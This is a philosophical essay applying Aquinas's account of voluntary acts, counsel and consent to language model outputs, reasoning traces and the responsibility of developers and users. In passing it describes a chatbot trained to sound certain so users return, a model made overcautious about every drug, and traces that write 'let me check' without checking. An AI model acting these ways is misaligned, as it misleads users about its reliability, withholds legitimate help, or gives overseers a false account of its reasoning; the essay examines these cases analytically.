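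The comma is a more serious problem, because it gives the model no reason to answer differently. If the reference is real with the comma and invented without it, we can't learn much about the model from either answer alone, just as we can't learn much about the brother from one remark after a sleepless night. The tester can still vary the wording and the random seed across hundreds of questions and measure how often the model invents a source. If that rate stays close to 30% whatever the punctuation, the model has a stable tendency, even though nobody can predict its answer to the next student.

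## The case that AI outputs are not acts, and that any voluntariness belongs to people

The main Thomist objection to comparing direct answers with half-deliberate acts is that only someone who is able to attend and consent can do so incompletely. We don't call a stone blind, because stones by nature lack the power of sight. Similarly, if a language model has no power to deliberate or consent, it does not fall short of anything when it answers without doing either. A model can still have a stable tendency to invent sources without ever doing anything semi-deliberately.

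### The argument from absent powers

Aquinas relies on a similar point in question 74, article 3, where an objector argues that animals also have a sensitive appetite but do not sin. Aquinas replies that the human sensitive appetite surpasses an animal's because it has a natural aptitude to obey reason, and that there can be sin in it only because of this aptitude.

Suppose a dog snatches a sausage from a plate, and a man who has just eaten feels sudden greed for the same sausage but leaves it alone. Although the dog acted on its desire and probably wanted the sausage more, only the man's greed can be disorderly in Aquinas's sense, because only the man has a faculty of reason that his appetite should obey.

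A dog also has more of what a semi-deliberate act requires than a model seems to have. It perceives the sausage and wants it, and Aquinas holds that animals act voluntarily in an imperfect sense. If the dog's leap is not a semi-deliberate act, there is even less reason to call a model's invented citation one.

The argument needs two premises:

1. Every semi-deliberate act belongs to an agent who has the powers of reason and will but uses them incompletely.
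2. A language model does not have these powers.

If both premises are true, no output is a semi-deliberate act, however much it looks like one. The first premise more or less follows from the definition of a semi-deliberate act, so the dispute is mainly about whether a model lacks the powers such an act requires.

### Will, understanding and an end of one's own

The Dominican Alejandro Crosthwaite argued at a March 2026 conference at the Angelicum, his order's university in Rome, that a language model predicts tokens from statistical patterns (OSV News, *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, 2026). In his view, it does not deliberate, has no will, and does not apprehend the good as something to which it is ordered. "Virtue is not correct output," he said, and AI "is never a moral subject."

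At the same conference Jean Gové, a priest who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, read aloud from Anthropic's guidelines for Claude. The audience of Thomists laughed at the company's hope that Claude will be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". Gové objected that the guidelines give Claude no definition of the good, no ranking of goods, and no end for its good actions to serve. He still hoped the guidelines would make Claude a safer tool.

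Two Vatican offices had taken a similar position in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They wrote that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that only the human, not the machine, is truly a moral agent, who makes free decisions and accepts their consequences. Pope Leo XIV has since written an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, which he signed on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

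Crosthwaite moves quickly from how a model works to what it lacks. We can't tell what the calculation behind each token achieves just from knowing that a model produces text one token at a time. Someone could correctly describe speech as a series of muscle contractions, but that wouldn't show that the speaker had no thoughts.

Tabaczek gives the premise a firmer basis in what kind of thing a model is. He regards AI systems as elaborate aggregates of parts, directed toward a goal from outside. He calls this "teleonomy", a term from biology for goal-directed behavior that results from running a program. A human being, by contrast, has an end that belongs to human nature, and can discover it consciously and choose it freely. Even if a system developed dispositions nobody planned, Tabaczek argues, they would still depend on the goals its engineers introduced.

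One could object that people also get their ends from elsewhere, since parents teach children what to want and Aquinas thinks that God gave human beings their final end. A Thomist can answer that God gives people an end by making them creatures for whom reaching that end is good. A student who learns the truth about chewing gum is better off in a small way, because knowing things is good for human beings. It is hard to see how an AI system is better off when a citation it gives is real.

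The strength of this answer depends on its metaphysics. Tabaczek holds that intellect and free will depend on an immaterial soul, so no improvement in the machinery could produce them. A reader who thinks the brain produces thought by purely physical means will not accept this, and will want another reason to deny that a model thinks.

The philosopher Michael Pakaluk (2026) argues in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not understand anything but only predicts the speech of people who do. One sign of this, he says, is that AI cannot genuinely contradict itself. When Socrates refutes Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus blushes. A person who discovers a contradiction in something he cares about has to respond. He may look into the matter further or refuse to think about it, and his response shows his character and may change it.

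Pakaluk writes about contradiction rather than voluntariness, but his argument is relevant to the chatbot that invented a reference and then apologized. If he is right, the two statements contradict each other, but the chatbot has not contradicted itself, because it never believed that the article existed. Its apology would then not be a sign of imperfect consent, since it had no conviction to regret.

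Pakaluk also goes too far in claiming that an AI has no aim at truth, even one imposed by its makers, and only the operational goal of predicting the next token. Developers who reward a model for correct solutions impose something like an aim at truth, at least in mathematics and programming. His main point still holds, because the aim comes from the developers. He also notes that a model will assert a contradiction if a user asks for one, but this is weaker evidence, since a logic teacher will do the same for a class.

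### Keshet: sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, reaches much the same conclusion without Catholic premises. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that only an agent who can make commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent regards its actions as its own and can answer for them, which requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself.

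He illustrates this by comparing a faulty thermometer with a person who has a false belief. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, so in his view only the student who believes in the nonexistent article has made a mistake, not the model that produced the reference.

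The title of his paper refers to the random draw that picks each token. Keshet argues that randomness makes an outcome uncertain without making anyone its author. So if the student asks her question twice and gets two different invented references, the difference does not show that the model chose between alternatives. Keshet is surely right, and Aquinas would say the same of dice. A developer can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and nobody would think that this took away the model's freedom.

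The point about sampling therefore refutes only a weak argument for AI agency. The case that AI outputs are not acts depends mostly on Keshet's claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. He draws on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols can mean anything if only other symbols define them.

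Keshet also argues that training captures statistical regularities in language, not meaning or truth. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. That fits the first stage, but in a later stage developers sample a model's own attempts at a problem and reward the correct ones. A model trained this way might still understand none of its answers, but Keshet needs more than an account of next-token prediction to show that.

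Keshet remarks that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. A politician may also contradict himself in two speeches, but a journalist can ask him which one he meant, and he then has to stand by one of them or admit that he doesn't care.

Keshet and Tabaczek would disagree about future machines. Keshet takes no position on whether meaning could arise from physical processes, and he limits his conclusion to systems that produce text roughly as current ones do, so a different design might change his mind. Tabaczek could not change his mind because of a new design without also giving up his account of the soul.

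Keshet and Thomists also draw different lines within human behavior. Keshet's example of behavior without commitment is a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. A Thomist would call the convulsion an act of a man, but would also ask whether the person had skipped his medication and gone driving. Keshet extends his argument to models that write out their reasoning, which he thinks still only select among continuations.

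### What an analogy can save

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and reply that two things may have a similar structure without having the same nature. Engineers speak of metal fatigue, although metal doesn't get tired. If someone bends a paper clip back and forth, small cracks grow until it snaps under a bend that it withstood before. The comparison with a tired muscle describes this fairly well, and correctly suggests that many small strains can do what one of them could not. But unlike a muscle, the paper clip doesn't recover with rest, and nobody blames it for breaking.

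Tabaczek leaves room for analogies of this kind. He suggests that a hypothetical medical system that uses one patient's data to recommend a suitable course of treatment could have "machine" prudence. He expects some classically minded readers to complain that the phrase blurs the difference between people and machines, and he mentions inventing new words for the dispositions of AI systems as one alternative. New words would be safer, but they would not carry over the distinctions that theologians worked out for human acts, which are the reason for making the comparison.

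The analogy works reasonably well as description. Aquinas's distinction between attention and intention helps describe a citation that serves the student's purpose although nothing seems to have attended to whether it was true. This description doesn't require the model to be a person.

The analogy may also help predict errors. If a direct answer is like a sudden act, many errors should occur because the model has the relevant information but does not apply it in time, as when GPT-3 wrote that whales have gills. Giving the model a chance to check its answer should then remove many of these errors. Experiments can test both predictions.

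Other predictions of the analogy fail. A proofreader tires and misses more mistakes in the last hour of the day, but a model that starts a new conversation at midnight has the same weights it had at nine in the morning. A man who blurts out something foolish at dinner may be more careful at the next one because he remembers how people reacted, but the student's chatbot, with its weights fixed, would be no more careful with the next student. Anyone who uses the analogy has to check it one feature at a time.

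Calling AI outputs "semi-deliberate" does not help to assign blame. The term served partly to mitigate guilt, and it makes no sense to reduce guilt that could never have been complete. Calling a false citation "only half-deliberate" might do harm if people took it as an excuse. A garage that blamed a crash on worn brakes would still have to explain why nobody had replaced them.

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List rejects the premise that a machine must lack these powers. He argues that a system has free will if it pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it has alternative courses of action, and those states make the difference to what it does. We have evidence for all three when assuming them explains the system's behavior better than describing its algorithms does. A chess computer fails this test because a simpler explanation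 works equally well. List does not claim that any present AI system passes it.

List allows the weighing of options to be "fast and instinctive", so on his account a direct answer could in principle be a free choice. But he says that moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will, and he thinks great apes plausibly have free will without being morally responsible. So even if List is right, a model with free will would not automatically deserve blame. A Thomist would probably place it near the animals, whose acts are imperfectly voluntary, although Aquinas would deny that animals choose.

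### The axe and the carpenter

If an output is not the model's act, it may still be the effect of an instrument that people use. Aquinas explains instruments with the example of an axe (*Tertia Pars*, q. 62, a. 1). Cutting is the axe's own action, which it has because it is sharp. It makes a couch only because a carpenter who knows how to make couches is moving it. The carpenter also depends on the axe, since he can make the couch only by cutting, and a blunt axe will spoil the work.

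On this account, a model's trained ability to produce fluent text is like the sharpness of the axe. When a particular text answers a question about chewing gum and memory, that is due to the student who asked and the people who built the model to answer questions.

Aquinas distinguishes inanimate instruments from living ones in the article about the distracted priest. An inanimate instrument, such as an axe used to make a couch, has no intention, and the motion it receives from its user takes the place of one. A minister is a living instrument who moves himself by his own will, so he needs an intention of his own. If a model is an inanimate instrument, its words can serve a purpose even though it intends nothing.

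The Vatican takes roughly this view in a note that calls AI a tool and not a person. According to the note, AI systems pursue goals that people have assigned, even when they follow paths that people can't reconstruct. The note also quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. Francis evidently had no objection to using the word "choice" by analogy.

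The comparison with an axe becomes strained when the instrument works out for itself how to reach a goal. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a book by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, whose Catholic scholars work with the Vatican, describes "agentic AI". A user gives such a program a broad goal, and it uses software and websites to achieve it by its own strategy. The scholars remark that the program itself would seem to act in the world.

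Suppose a woman tells a program of this kind to book her the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and it books one with a nine-hour stop in the middle of the night. She intended to go to Lisbon, and that intention still governs the booking after she stops thinking about it. She did not intend the long stop, but she asked only for a low price and could have asked to see the flight first. Her purpose makes the booking hers, but the stop is hers only as far as she could have expected something like it.

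The more freely a program works, the less of its output anyone foresees. The Vatican offices concede that as systems become better at learning independently, people may lose some control over them. On Thomist principles, the voluntariness that people lose in this way does not pass to the machine. Some outputs may not be voluntary on anyone's part, like the fall of a roof tile that the owner inspected the week before.

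### A developer who foresees false statements

Many false outputs are easier to foresee than a falling tile. Suppose a company finds in testing that its chatbot, without a search tool, invents 2 of every 100 references it gives. If users ask for 50,000 references a day, the company can expect about 1,000 false ones, though it cannot predict which users will receive them.

These falsehoods may be voluntary in their cause. The company foresaw at least how often they would occur, and it could have added a search tool, trained the model to say when it was unsure, or delayed the release. Whether it had a duty to do so depends mostly on how the product is used. A company that sells a program for naming racehorses has little duty to prevent false references, but one that sells advice on drug doses has a serious duty, because a nurse may rely on an answer without being able to check it.

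The earlier contrast between two men who swear from habit also applies to companies. A company that knows its error rate and does nothing resembles the man who has never tried to stop. If another company with the same rate works hard to reduce it, the errors that remain may not be its fault, even though a student who receives one can't tell which kind of company it came from.

Releasing a useful chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes can pass the manuals' test for accepting a foreseen bad effect. The case is worse if the company trains the chatbot to sound certain about everything because certainty keeps users coming back. The company then wants doubtful references to sound as reliable as good ones, so it intends their misleading tone rather than merely accepting it as a side effect.

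Even then, nobody at the company has lied to the student about chewing gum, since nobody there knew of her question. The fault is closer to negligence, like that of a builder whose balcony collapses. The developer is responsible for something its product did, unlike a drunk man who breaks a window himself. But if the marketing department has seen the test results and still advertises "references you can trust", it is lying in the ordinary sense.

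"The company" also stands for many people who knew different things. An engineer may have reported the error rate, a manager may have ignored the report, and a customer's technician may have switched off the search tool to save money. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but does not divide it among them. The Vatican offices admit that opaque systems make this difficult, and ask for accountability at every stage. Thomist categories can help a little, because they require us to ask separately what each person foresaw and could have changed.

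The Vatican offices also want ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI to rest with human decision-makers. This is reasonable as a rule for organizing the work, but it doesn't mean that someone is guilty every time an AI system causes harm. If nobody could have foreseen a particular failure, the people involved are no more guilty than the man whose orange juice someone secretly mixed with vodka.

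### The user who approves without reading

In *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, Peirats and Arteaga (2026) try to work out which parts of a decision a person may hand over to AI. They start from Aquinas's account of prudence, the virtue of practical judgment. A prudent person takes counsel about the means, judges what counsel has found, and then commands the action. They give AI a legitimate role in counsel but reserve command for human beings, because command presupposes a choice of the will, and a machine has no will.

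Suppose a doctor is puzzled by a rash and asks an AI system for possible causes. It lists eleven, including one she had forgotten. She examines the patient again, decides that the forgotten cause is the right one, and prescribes a cream. The prescription is her act, even though the system widened her deliberation.

Peirats and Arteaga say that AI does not really inquire. They compare it to what Aquinas calls *eustochia*, a quick and lucky guess at the means, and contrast this with good counsel, which takes time and seeks a good end. AI can still have a role in inquiry, though that may seem to be in tension with their claim. People often use a library catalog to deliberate, and a catalog can't inquire either.

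It is harder to defend their claim that AI tends to precipitation, the vice of rushing into action without taking counsel. The argument from absent powers implies that only someone who could have taken counsel can be hasty. It would be more accurate to say that a fast, confident answer tempts its reader to be hasty.

The line between counsel and command is also harder to draw in practice than in theory. The doctor received eleven possibilities and had to choose. If the system had offered a single diagnosis with an "Approve" button, it would have done most of the choosing before she began, leaving her only to accept or refuse.

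Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to protect this last step. Peirats and Arteaga treat it as a legal counterpart to reserving command for people, since it requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's results and override them. The article also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Peirats and Arteaga say that an operator who approves a result uncritically, for fear of contradicting the statistics, has abdicated responsibility, and that it is not enough for a person to be physically present.

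Fear is only one reason for uncritical approval, and Prümmer and colleagues would treat it differently from inattention. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company approves letters that an AI system has drafted. One letter refuses a widow's claim because her husband's policy had lapsed, although the same screen shows that he had paid. The clerk might approve it in several ways:

- She sees the payment but is afraid to overrule the system. Her advertence is full, and fear alone does not make a serious wrong a slight one. She is the most responsible, although she may also feel the most pressure.
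- She half notices that a date looks odd, but she is already moving on to the next letter. This is a semi-deliberate act in the strict sense.
- She presses the button with her mind on her holiday and notices nothing. At that moment the movement of her finger is not much different from stroking a beard. But if she decided that morning to stop reading the letters, the decision governs every approval that follows, as a plan to commit perjury governs an oath recited absently.

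So producing the letter may well have involved a semi-deliberate act, but the act was the clerk's. The confessors' questions also make proper sense when put to her. She can say whether she would certainly have refused to send the letter if she had thought about it, and whether she was sorry as soon as she realized what she had done.

The clerk's manager may be more to blame than she is. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a letter properly, and he expects her to approve 200 in an eight-hour day. She has time to check 48. He can foresee that at least 152 letters will go out without a proper check, and he can change the quota. Her approval of each letter implies that she checked it properly, but he has made that impossible, so her approval doesn't transfer his share of the responsibility to her.

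The Vatican says that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated. This is easier to accept when the person chose to delegate than when she is a clerk whose employer chose for her. The clerk could still refuse to send a letter she knows is wrong, or complain about her quota of 200 letters, but she can't read them all.

Crosthwaite worried more about what such work does to people than about whether a machine could be virtuous. He said that if AI replaces a person's practical judgment, her prudence weakens. Catherine Droste, a Dominican sister who also teaches at the Angelicum, told OSV News that people can use AI prudently but need some prudence before they start. The clerk may have had enough prudence in her first week, when she still opened the payment records. After a year of approving letters she has not read, she probably no longer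 decides each morning not to read them.

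## The case that a reasoning trace brings an answer closer to choice

The chatbot that invented a study on chewing gum had no chance to catch its mistake before it began to reply, but a reasoning trace gives a model that chance. In a trace, a model can list several possible answers, compare them, correct an earlier error, recall a relevant rule, and abandon the answer it would have given without the trace. People do much the same when they deliberate, and for Aquinas deliberation prepares for choice. So someone could grant that a direct answer is at most like an automatic act and still claim that an answer reached through a trace is closer to a chosen one.

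Aquinas links *consilium*, the Latin word for deliberation, with people sitting together to confer. He explains that practical decisions depend on many circumstances and that one person notices what another misses (*Question 14. Counsel, which precedes choice*, in an older Dominican translation on the Catholic website New Advent). A reasoning trace can have a similar advantage, because a later line can add a circumstance that an earlier line left out.

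### How developers train models to reason

A model that has only learned to predict text will often write out some working if a prompt asks for it. Developers make this working more useful by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behavior more probable. In a simple version, they give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation. The model makes 16 attempts, each with its own trace and final answer. A program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average reward of the group:

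score of an attempt = *r* − average *r*

If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the scores. If traces that include a check reach the right answer more often, the model learns over many thousands of problems to check more often. This is how DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to go back over its first approach.

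In this version nobody grades the trace, so a pointless remark in a successful attempt gets the same +0.75 as the step that solved the problem. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that every line of a trace helps.

Solving equations is also not deliberation, or "counsel", in Aquinas's sense, because counsel concerns what to do in particular circumstances and an equation has the same solution whoever asks. Aquinas quotes the saying that "Every counsel is an inquiry; but not every inquiry is a counsel." A model that learns to check its algebra may also learn to check its advice, but that would need separate evidence.

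Some developers also train models to reason about written rules before answering. For OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, researchers gave a model requests together with the relevant safety policy and had it write traces that applied the policy. A second model scored the results, and the researchers kept those that scored well. They then trained the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall the rules. Further reinforcement learning rewarded answers that followed the policy.

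A rule someone else wrote may still belong to the model's own deliberation. Aquinas answers a similar objection about people who take counsel on points of law, although they did not make the law. He says the law still directs what they do, because its command is "one reason for doing something."

### A question about a swollen knee

Suppose a 68-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has twisted his knee, it is swollen, and he takes tablets for his heart. He asks how much ibuprofen he can take. Answering directly, the model gives a common over-the-counter dose for adults, 200 to 400 milligrams up to three times a day with food.

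With a trace, the model starts by writing down the same dose, then returns to the heart tablets. He hasn't said what they are. They may include a blood thinner such as warfarin, which can cause dangerous bleeding in combination with ibuprofen, or they may only lower his cholesterol. The model lists three possible replies: give the dose with a warning, refuse to help, or ask about the tablets. It writes that he might overlook a warning and that a refusal would leave him in pain. It therefore replies that he should not take ibuprofen yet, asks what the tablets are called, and suggests icing the knee and checking with a pharmacist.

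| Feature of deliberation | Does it appear in the trace? |
|---|---|
| A doubtful matter that depends on circumstances | Yes, since the safe answer depends on which tablets he takes |
| Comparison of several means | Yes, between a warning, a refusal and a question |
| Revision of a first judgment | Yes, since the model drops the usual dose |
| A conclusion that can be carried out at once | Yes, to ask for the name of the tablets |
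| An end that the deliberator wants | Only the man clearly wants relief from the pain |
| Consent to the means | Nothing in the trace shows it |

The example counts against part of what Peirats and Arteaga say about AI and counsel. The model's answer is not a quick guess, though they compare AI's output to one. The model also holds back the dose until it has the missing fact, as a person in doubt would, whereas they say that a machine does not doubt.

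Their argument that good counsel must serve a good end is stronger, because a model could write an equally careful trace about how to hide a theft. They also deny that AI has *gnome*, the ability to judge when a case calls for an exception to the common rules. The knee example doesn't refute this, because the warning about blood thinners is itself a common rule.

### A conclusion that nobody wants

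A person can complete an inquiry without wanting to act on it. A pharmacy student who gets the man's question in an exam may go through the same steps and write that she would ask about the tablets, although the man is fictional.

In New Advent's *Question 15. Consent, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas says that a person first apprehends an end, then desires it, then takes counsel about the means, and finally desires the means. Consent belongs to the last step. Aquinas quotes the eighth-century theologian John Damascene, who said there is no consent if a man judges "without affection for that of which he judges." A reasoning trace may therefore contain a complete inquiry but no consent.

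One reply is that the model, unlike the student, acts on its conclusion. It writes that it should ask about the tablets, and then it asks. In New Advent's *Question 17. The acts commanded by the will*, Aquinas similarly distinguishes between reason telling someone "This is what you should do" and reason telling him "Do this," which alone moves him to act.

However, Aquinas adds that the will gives reason's command its power to move us to act. A smoke alarm also acts on a reading, and nobody thinks it consents to ringing. The reply shows that the conclusion of a trace can have an effect, but not that anything in the model accepted that conclusion.

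This objection also clarifies what it could mean for a trace to bring an answer "closer" to choice. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*, Aquinas says that choice is a movement of the will ordered by reason, and that it requires a prior comparison but does not consist in it. A trace could supply something like the order, but not the movement. If the argument from absent powers is right and a model has no will, a longer or better trace will not give it one.

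### Where the end comes from

Aquinas holds that deliberation also needs the will at the start, because people deliberate only when they already want some end. In the knee example, the end came from the man's question and from the training that disposes the model to help people who ask.

A defender can reply that people often deliberate about how to reach ends they did not choose. Aquinas says a physician takes health as a starting point and does not choose it. A doctor on a night shift treats the patients who come in without first deciding whether to aim at health.

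She can still question an end by treating it as a means to something else, and a model can do the same in a trace. If the man says he wants ibuprofen so that he can play tennis tomorrow, the model may write that dulling the pain would make him more likely to injure the knee further. It is then evaluating pain relief as a means to a healthy knee. The model has to stop at some end it takes for granted, but so do people, since Aquinas holds that no one chooses the last end.

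However, the doctor does want her patients to get well, even if she did not invent that end. The defender needs a reason to think that an end developers trained into a model could belong to the model in a similar way.

In New Advent's *Question 9. That which moves the will*, Aquinas argues that only what causes a thing's nature can give it a natural movement. A man can throw a stone upward, but that movement is not natural to the stone. A prompt is like the throw, because it directs the model for one conversation. Training is closer to giving the model a nature, because it forms the dispositions that the model brings to every prompt. An aim that comes from training is therefore more plausibly the model's own than one that comes from a prompt.

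Aquinas would reject the rest of the comparison. He argues that only God can cause a will, partly because the will is directed to good in general, and a particular cause cannot give that universal inclination. Developers who reward correct solutions and approved answers are particular causes in this sense. A reader who rejects his theology can still ask whether a model wants anything, and a trace that mentions an aim is weak evidence that the model does.

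Aquinas says we also take counsel about other people's actions when affection makes their concerns ours, or when they act for us as a servant acts for a master. In the knee example, the decision is the man's because he will swallow the tablets. If the model has no affection for him, it may be more accurate to say that he is deliberating with the help of the trace, and that the inquiry is counsel because of the end he wants.

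### The regress objection

Even if the end could be the model's own, the trace still doesn't seem to be deliberation, because the model generates each token without deliberating about it. When it writes "but which tablets?", it has not first considered whether to write "but". If no step is deliberate, the trace looks like a longer series of automatic acts, and it is hard to see how adding more of them could produce deliberation. Further traces to plan the first would not help, because the model would generate their tokens in the same way.

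Human deliberation is open to this objection too. A woman planning dinner for a friend remembers that he is allergic to nuts. She did not decide to remember it, because she would already have needed to have the allergy in mind. Each of her thoughts may come to her this way, but she is still deliberating about dinner.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a related regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the theory that an act is intelligent only if the person first thinks about how to do it. Thinking is itself something that people do well or badly, so under this theory it would also require earlier thinking, which leads to an endless series like the one De Haan describes for voluntary acts. Ryle concluded that an act is intelligent because of the way the person does it, and that no separate act of thinking has to come first.

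Deliberation can't require every thought in it to be deliberate. Thoughts that aren't deliberate must therefore be able to add up to deliberation if they are connected in the right way, just as a proof is made of lines that aren't themselves proofs. The tokens in a reasoning trace could add up to deliberation in the same way.

Aquinas agrees that people do not control what occurs to them. In New Advent's translation of question 17, he says that grasping a truth is not in our power. But we can direct ourselves to use our reason and pay attention, and we can often give or withhold assent. The woman can decide to think about her guest, even though she can't decide to remember the allergy. If it then occurs to her that he has probably outgrown it, she can refuse to rely on that thought.

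The same structure appears in a trace. Once the model has written that it should check the man's medicines, it is more likely to go through them. It may also write that the tablets are probably harmless, then add that it has no evidence for this. A Thomist will object that the woman's will directs her attention, while in the model one piece of text only makes another more probable. This objection is serious, but it rests on the absence of a will and no longer on a regress.

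Aquinas also explains why deliberation does not go on forever. The person deliberating takes for granted the end, facts known through the senses, such as that this is bread, and general truths, such as that people need food. He finishes when he reaches something he can do immediately. He could always look into more, but he does not have to. The model's trace has similar limits, since it starts from the fact that the knee is swollen and finishes with a question the model can ask at once. If the trace hit a token limit halfway through, it would end without a conclusion, as a person's deliberation does when he runs out of time to decide.

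A different regress concerns the will. A man who deliberates about how to be cured of a disease did not always want to be cured, so something made him start wanting it. Aquinas argues in question 9 that if his own will did this, it must have done so through deliberation, which would depend on an earlier act of will, and so on. He concludes that something outside the will first moves it, and he identifies this mover as God.

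Scholars disagree about how much depends on this outside mover. The philosopher David Gallagher tried to avoid an infinite series by saying that the act of will that directs reason's attention is the choice itself, so the two happen together. In *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, Dewan (1999) objects that Aquinas describes a real series of causes, in which the will moves itself by means of deliberation, and that only something outside the person can begin it.

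Dewan's reading is more favorable to reasoning traces than Gallagher's. If human deliberation has its first cause outside the person, a trace is not disqualified merely because a prompt or a training program started it. Gallagher places the decisive control in an act of will in the choice itself, and a trace written beforehand could not provide that act.

But Dewan also stresses that God moves the will toward good in general and leaves it undetermined about particular goods. It isn't clear that developers do anything like this, so the difficulty about where the end comes from remains. The lack of deliberation over each token doesn't make that difficulty worse.

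### What a trace would have to do

The regress objection fails, but text that looks like deliberation may still not be deliberation. Aquinas discusses a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads, finds no scent on two of the roads, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. He replies in question 13 (on New Advent) that the order in a movement can come from whoever caused it. The hound behaves cleverly because God gave it that nature, just as a clock keeps time because of human skill.

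The order in a trace could likewise come from the developers and from the people whose writing the model learned from. The comparison with a clock is inexact because nobody worked out in advance what the model would write about this man's tablets. A model's traces also vary a good deal with the question, unlike the webs of Aquinas's spiders. Still, a model could have learned to write phrases such as "let me check" without checking anything. A trace would have to meet three conditions to count as even an analogue of deliberation.

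The trace must bear on the answer. Let *q* be the question, *t* the trace, *t*′ a trace that reaches a different conclusion, and *a* the answer. The model's probability of giving that answer should then depend on which trace it has written:

P(*a* | *q*, *t*) ≠ P(*a* | *q*, *t*′)

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by changing the trace. For example, they might replace the lines about blood thinners with lines concluding that the man's tablets are harmless. If the model is just as likely to tell him not to take ibuprofen, the original lines did not influence its advice as they seemed to. An answer can depend on the trace even if the trace confirms the model's first answer, provided that a different conclusion in the trace would have changed it.

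The trace must also have been able to reach a different conclusion. According to Dewan, Aquinas bases freedom of choice on the fact that deliberation is not a demonstration and can reach opposite conclusions. Reason can find some good and some lack of good in any particular option. For example, ibuprofen reduces swelling but may cause bleeding, while acetaminophen is usually safer with a blood thinner but does less for the swelling. If a company had trained its model to recommend one brand of painkiller whatever the user said, the model could still list the advantages of each drug, but its conclusion would have been fixed in advance.

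A random draw that sometimes produced another brand would not bring the answer closer to choice, for the reason Keshet gives about sampling. It must be possible for other considerations to prevail and lead to a different conclusion. Aquinas sets a higher standard for human choice, in which a person can look at the same two options and choose either by attending to a different aspect of them.

Finally, the answer must depend on the reasons the trace gives. In *On Evil*, Aquinas gives three explanations of why the will prefers one aspect of a thing to another. A man's reason may judge that one aspect outweighs the other, as when he puts his health before his pleasure. He may happen to think of one circumstance and not another. Or his disposition, such as anger, may affect how things look to him. A model might similarly recommend against ibuprofen because the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit,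 because the word "bleeding" happened to appear in the prompt, or because training had made it overcautious about every drug. The trace could read the same in all three cases, but only in the first would the answer depend on the stated reason.

A tester can try to separate these cases by changing the facts. The advice should change if the man says his tablets only lower his cholesterol, since the concern about blood thinners then disappears, but it should stay the same if he says he lives in Leeds. A trace could bear on the answer and be open to different conclusions, yet still fail this test because mentioning Leeds changed the advice.

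None of these conditions requires the model to want the man's knee to get better. A trace that met all three would be analogous to counsel, but it would not show that the model had consented to anything.

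## Evidence on planning, attention and self-correction in direct answers

The comparison of direct answers with automatic acts relies mostly on the lack of visible working, but a model could do something like deliberation without displaying it. The model calculates each token through a long series of steps called layers. At each layer, the state of the calculation is a list of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers are associated with particular concepts, such as Texas or rabbits. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the output changes.

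Most of the detailed experiments come from Anthropic, which has studied its own models.

### A rhyme word in place before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has "to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, and found that it did. Although it writes one token at a time, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line.

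When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the change worked only when they made it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, since "rabbit" made the model more likely to write "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal.

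Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the method may have missed the planning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw similar planning in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was about to end a line with "the coming fight", but when the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in its activations, it wrote "morning light".

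These results count against the comparison with stroking a beard, because the model fitted a series of different words to its ending and used different ones when the ending changed. This is more like skilled habit, even though "rabbit" could be called an imagined end, as Aquinas calls the end of the absent-minded gesture. A practiced poet may settle on a rhyme and write toward it without inquiry, as the harpist plays her chords.

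However, a poet who found herself heading for "green" would probably notice that it didn't rhyme with "grab it" and choose another word. The model wrote toward "green" anyway. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers may have inserted the word too strongly for any check to overcome. But nothing in the experiment shows the model testing its planned word against the purpose of the couplet.

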